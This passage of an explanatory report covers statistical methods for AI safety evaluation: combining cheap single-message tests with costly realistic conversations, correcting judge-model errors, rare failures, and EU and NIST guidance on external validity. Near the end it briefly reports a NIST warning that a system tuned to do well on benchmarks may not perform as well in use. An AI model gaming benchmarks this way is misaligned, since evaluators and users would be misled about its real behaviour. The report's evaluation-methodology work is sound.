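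*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) traces the arithmetic for combining the two kinds of test to control variates, a classical way of reducing random error in computer simulations. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version in which a machine-learning system supplies the cheap results. The method's confidence intervals are valid whatever system makes the predictions, and better predictions make them narrower.

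### What the cheap runs are worth

In an invented example, a cheap run costs $0.05 and a realistic one $20. Running 20,000 cheap tests and 400 realistic ones costs $1,000 plus $8,000. The same $9,000 would buy 450 realistic runs and nothing else. If the failure rate is 10% on both tests, the standard error with the best weight is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9}\;\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{400} + \frac{\rho^2}{20{,}000}}$$

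where ρ is the correlation between failing the cheap test and failing the realistic one, case by case. With 450 realistic runs alone, the standard error is 1.41 points.

| Correlation | Realistic failures that also fail the cheap test | Standard error (points) | Realistic runs alone that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 37% | 1.43 | 439 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 1.30 | 530 |
| 0.8 | 82% | 0.92 | 1,073 |
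| 0.95 | 95.5% | 0.51 | 3,462 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the $9,000 gives the same precision as about $21,500 spent on realistic runs alone. At 0.3, the tester would have done slightly better without the cheap runs. The two designs are equally precise at a correlation of about 0.34.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* points out that a well-chosen weight can guarantee a result at least as precise as the realistic runs alone. But that comparison is with the original 400 realistic runs, and it leaves out the 50 more that the $1,000 spent on cheap runs would have bought. A badly chosen weight can also make the result less precise. With a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 1.5 points for the 400 realistic runs alone to about 1.8.

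A tester who knew in advance that the correlation was only 0.3 could buy about 2,800 cheap runs and 443 realistic ones and reach 1.37 points, which hardly justifies running two tests.

### How closely cheap and realistic tests agree

A cheap test's value for forecasting therefore depends on a correlation that testers rarely measure. This correlation differs from Brunswik's, which for benchmarks would be calculated across models. A benchmark could rank twenty models correctly and still predict poorly which conversations one of them will get wrong.

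Most published uses of the correction in AI evaluation combine a judge model's verdicts with human labels for the same output. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which only the judge scores a large set of outputs, and both the judge and people score a small one. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applied it to the quality of ranked search results, on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product. People had labelled single documents, but the score applied to whole searches, so the method needed adapting. Safety testers have the same difficulty if people rate single replies and the forecast is about whole conversations.

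Even judges may agree with people too little to help much. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons. If there were no ties and both sides were chosen equally often, that would be a correlation of about 0.37, barely above break-even in the invented example. To address this, the paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and using the judge only there. ImpactBench's judge did better, with a kappa of 0.667. This would equal the correlation if the judge and the experts flagged the same share of cases.

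Another way to correct a judge is to solve the earlier formula for judge errors for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that correcting a judge with human labels gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true rate. The correction works poorly when failures are rare. Suppose the earlier judge, which errs in one case in six, grades a model that is harmful 1% of the time. If the tester estimates the judge's false-alarm rate at 14.7% instead of the true 16.7%, the corrected harm rate is 3.9%. Even if the tester checked 350 harmless replies by hand, the estimated false-alarm rate would have a standard error of two percentage points.

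All these figures come from scoring the same output in two ways. The correlation is probably lower when the cheap test is a single message and the realistic one is a long conversation with a person, because the model produces different replies in each. The larger tau-bench study has suitable data for checking this, since people and simulated customers did the same 165 tasks, but it measured success rather than harm. NIST's ARIA pilot compared averages for whole applications, so it gives no correlation across individual cases. NIST still lists as an open question whether AI evaluation results generalise to real-world settings.

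Random variation between runs limits the correlation. If every case had the same 10% chance of failing on each run, even two runs of the identical test would be uncorrelated. This matters for agents because the same agent often gets different results on the same task under identical conditions, as researchers who had tested 14 leading models report in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Repeating the cheap test and averaging the results can help. For the same $1,000, the tester in the example could run 4,000 cases five times each.

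A large difference in failure rates also limits the correlation between two tests. If a model fails 1% of single-turn tests and 10% of realistic conversations, the correlation cannot exceed 0.30, even if every case that fails the single-turn test also fails in the realistic conversation. A single-turn test that scores replies from 1 to 10, instead of pass or fail, might avoid this limit by detecting near-failures.

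### Failures that the realistic sample never contains

The correction can use only what happened in the realistic runs. If a failure occurs once in 5,000 realistic conversations, a sample of 400 has about an 8% chance of including it. If the failure also never appears in the cheap test, perhaps because it needs 20 messages to develop, the other 92% or so of such samples give an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero, leaving the tester more confident in this wrong estimate than in any other result.

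If the failure occurs once in the 400 runs, the estimated rate is 0.25%, which is 12.5 times too high. The estimate is unbiased because many low results and a few very high ones would average out over repeated tests, but this doesn't help a developer who does only one set of 400 runs. If there are no failures in 400 runs, the rate is probably below 3/400, or 0.75%. A tester would need about 15,000 realistic runs, costing $300,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

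The tester is better off if the cheap test can trigger the failure. Suppose it flags 40 of the 20,000 cases. A random sample of 400 would include fewer than one of those 40 on average, so the tester would learn almost nothing about whether they are real failures. Running the realistic test on all 40 costs $800 and shows which ones are real, but it doesn't reveal failures that the cheap test misses.

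The correction also doesn't make the test cases representative of real use. If all 20,000 come from a benchmark's list of hazards, the corrected figure is a precise forecast only for users whose requests resemble those cases.

### Choosing cases for the costlier tests

Testers can use the results of the cheap test to choose which cases to test realistically. The cheap test in the example flags 2,000 of the 20,000 cases. With a correlation of 0.8, the realistic test would find failures in 82% of the flagged cases and 2% of the others. A tester who wants to find failures should therefore use all 400 realistic runs on flagged cases, which would yield about 328 failures instead of the 40 expected from a random sample.

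For a forecast, most of the runs should go to cases that passed. The best split is about 93 flagged cases and 307 unflagged ones, which brings the standard error down to 0.84 points. Each unflagged case in the sample stands for about 59 others, so an error there costs more. The tester then has to weight the two groups by their size:

$$0.1 \times 82\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 10\%$$

Simply pooling the 400 results would give 21%, about twice the true rate. In practice, the tester would need a small pilot to estimate the 82% and the 2% before choosing the split.

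A correct overall average can still be wrong for a particular group, as with the judge that missed half of one model's unacceptable Japanese replies. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* estimates a separate rate for each subgroup, using the cheap results to reduce random error, not to replace trusted labels. Separate estimates require a larger number of realistic runs. If the 400 realistic runs in the example are split evenly across ten languages, each language gets 40, and each estimate has a standard error of about 2.9 points even at a correlation of 0.8. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites work from 2024 that adapts the method to language-model tests with separate groups of cases.

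Government evaluators recommend a similar division of labour. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), describes automated tests as most useful for a baseline or for screening, alongside periodic human review. It advises testers to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate can lead testers to favour whatever a machine can score easily.

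It is worth looking closely at flagged failures and also at cases where two judges disagree, where a rewording changes the verdict, or where one language gives a result unlike the rest. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations with a search of this kind. Someone who knows the relevant language can check each case in minutes, so these checks can come before any test with paid participants.

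### Changing one condition at a time

Before running realistic tests, a tester can find out which conditions matter for a particular model. For example, the tester could take 100 cases from a benchmark of 1,000, run them unchanged, and then rerun them with one change at a time: a new wording, another language, a ten-message conversation, and the product's own system prompt. That makes 500 runs. A fifth change, to the judge's instructions, needs no new replies because the tester can rescore the old ones.

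Using the same 100 cases in every condition makes the comparisons more precise. Suppose 10 cases fail as single messages and 22 fail as long conversations, where 14 cases fail only as long conversations and 2 fail only as single messages. The failure rate rises by 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A rise of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. This design is useful for finding the one or two conditions worth more resources, but it is poor at showing that a condition makes no difference.

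Changing one condition at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two conditions are combined. Suppose a model fails 2% of short English cases, 3% of long English ones and 3% of short Hindi ones. If the effects simply added up, it would fail 4% of long Hindi cases, but the real figure could be 20%. One more batch of 100 cases, with every condition set to a realistic value at once, would reveal a gap of that size but not which combination of conditions caused it.

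The Princeton University researchers recommend testing agents by rewording the instructions, changing the format of the data and making tools fail. They found that agents often handle real breakdowns well, such as a tool timing out, but do worse when someone words the same instruction differently. If that holds for safety too, it makes sense to vary the wording early, especially as it is one of the easiest conditions to change.

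### Reporting what was left out

Readers can judge how far a score applies only if the publisher lists the conditions behind it. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 72 (34%) explicitly state their blind spots, such as the risk that a model saw the test questions in training. Yu and colleagues want every benchmark to list the risks it includes and excludes, along with its assumptions about deployment. They also suggest calling a result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because readers are more likely to apply a probability to other settings.

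A useful report on a hypothetical pharmacy chatbot might give an unsafe-response rate of 3% for 5,000 single messages in English and 7% for 200 ten-message conversations with paid adults. It would also note that nobody tested other languages, children or uploaded photographs. If the testers ran some cases both ways, they should publish the correlation between the two sets of results so that others can decide whether the cheaper single-message test is worth repeating.

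The evidence a publisher needs depends on the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a conclusion needs stronger justification the further it goes beyond what the test measured. A count of harmful replies to medical questions supports a claim about how the model answers those questions fairly directly. A claim that the model is ready for use in a clinic needs evidence that the questions cover the possible harms and that the results hold in clinical use.

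Statistical models can narrow part of the gap. A February 2026 NIST report used 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks to show how to estimate a model's accuracy on further questions of the same kind, with a suitable margin of error. The estimate covers a wider pool of questions, but only under the same test conditions.

### What officials ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI formally requires external validity from the companies that sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and to large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, so it mostly doesn't cover a homework helper's everyday mistakes.

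Signatories to the Code have to ensure that their evaluations are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. External validity means that the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer may show this by documenting the test environment, how diverse it is and how it differs from real use. The Code sets no minimum correlation or maximum error, so a developer could apparently satisfy it by describing the differences without measuring their effect. It is more specific about set-up, which has to match the expected context of use, for instance by giving the model equivalent tools.

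The Code also allows a form of staged testing, in which a developer can skip independent outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks of dangerous ability, beyond a negligible margin. It must also introduce no new risk scenarios and have no known differences that would make it riskier. This is a reasonable way to save money if the benchmarks track dangerous ability closely, but if they don't, the developer may skip an outside evaluation that would have found dangerous abilities the benchmarks missed.

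American guidance is voluntary and less demanding. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST's draft on automated benchmarks lists external validity as a principle of test design, along with comparability and cost control. The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals and not apply results beyond a benchmark's intended scope. It describes automated benchmarks as less suitable for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people, which covers much chatbot use.

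The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft. It advises that a test's prompts, style of interaction and difficulty should resemble real use "as far as is practical", and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of how models tend to behave, attacks on safeguards and studies with people, although safety forecasts depend on these. For studies with people, it refers readers to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which covers them from design to documentation.

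Another NIST report, published in March (NIST, 2026), says monitoring after release is necessary to check that a system works as expected in real situations and to catch unforeseen outputs. In August, NIST (2026) opened a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon for comment, which covers evaluations of real-world impact. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) reports that the draft warns that a system tuned to do well on benchmarks may not perform as well in use.
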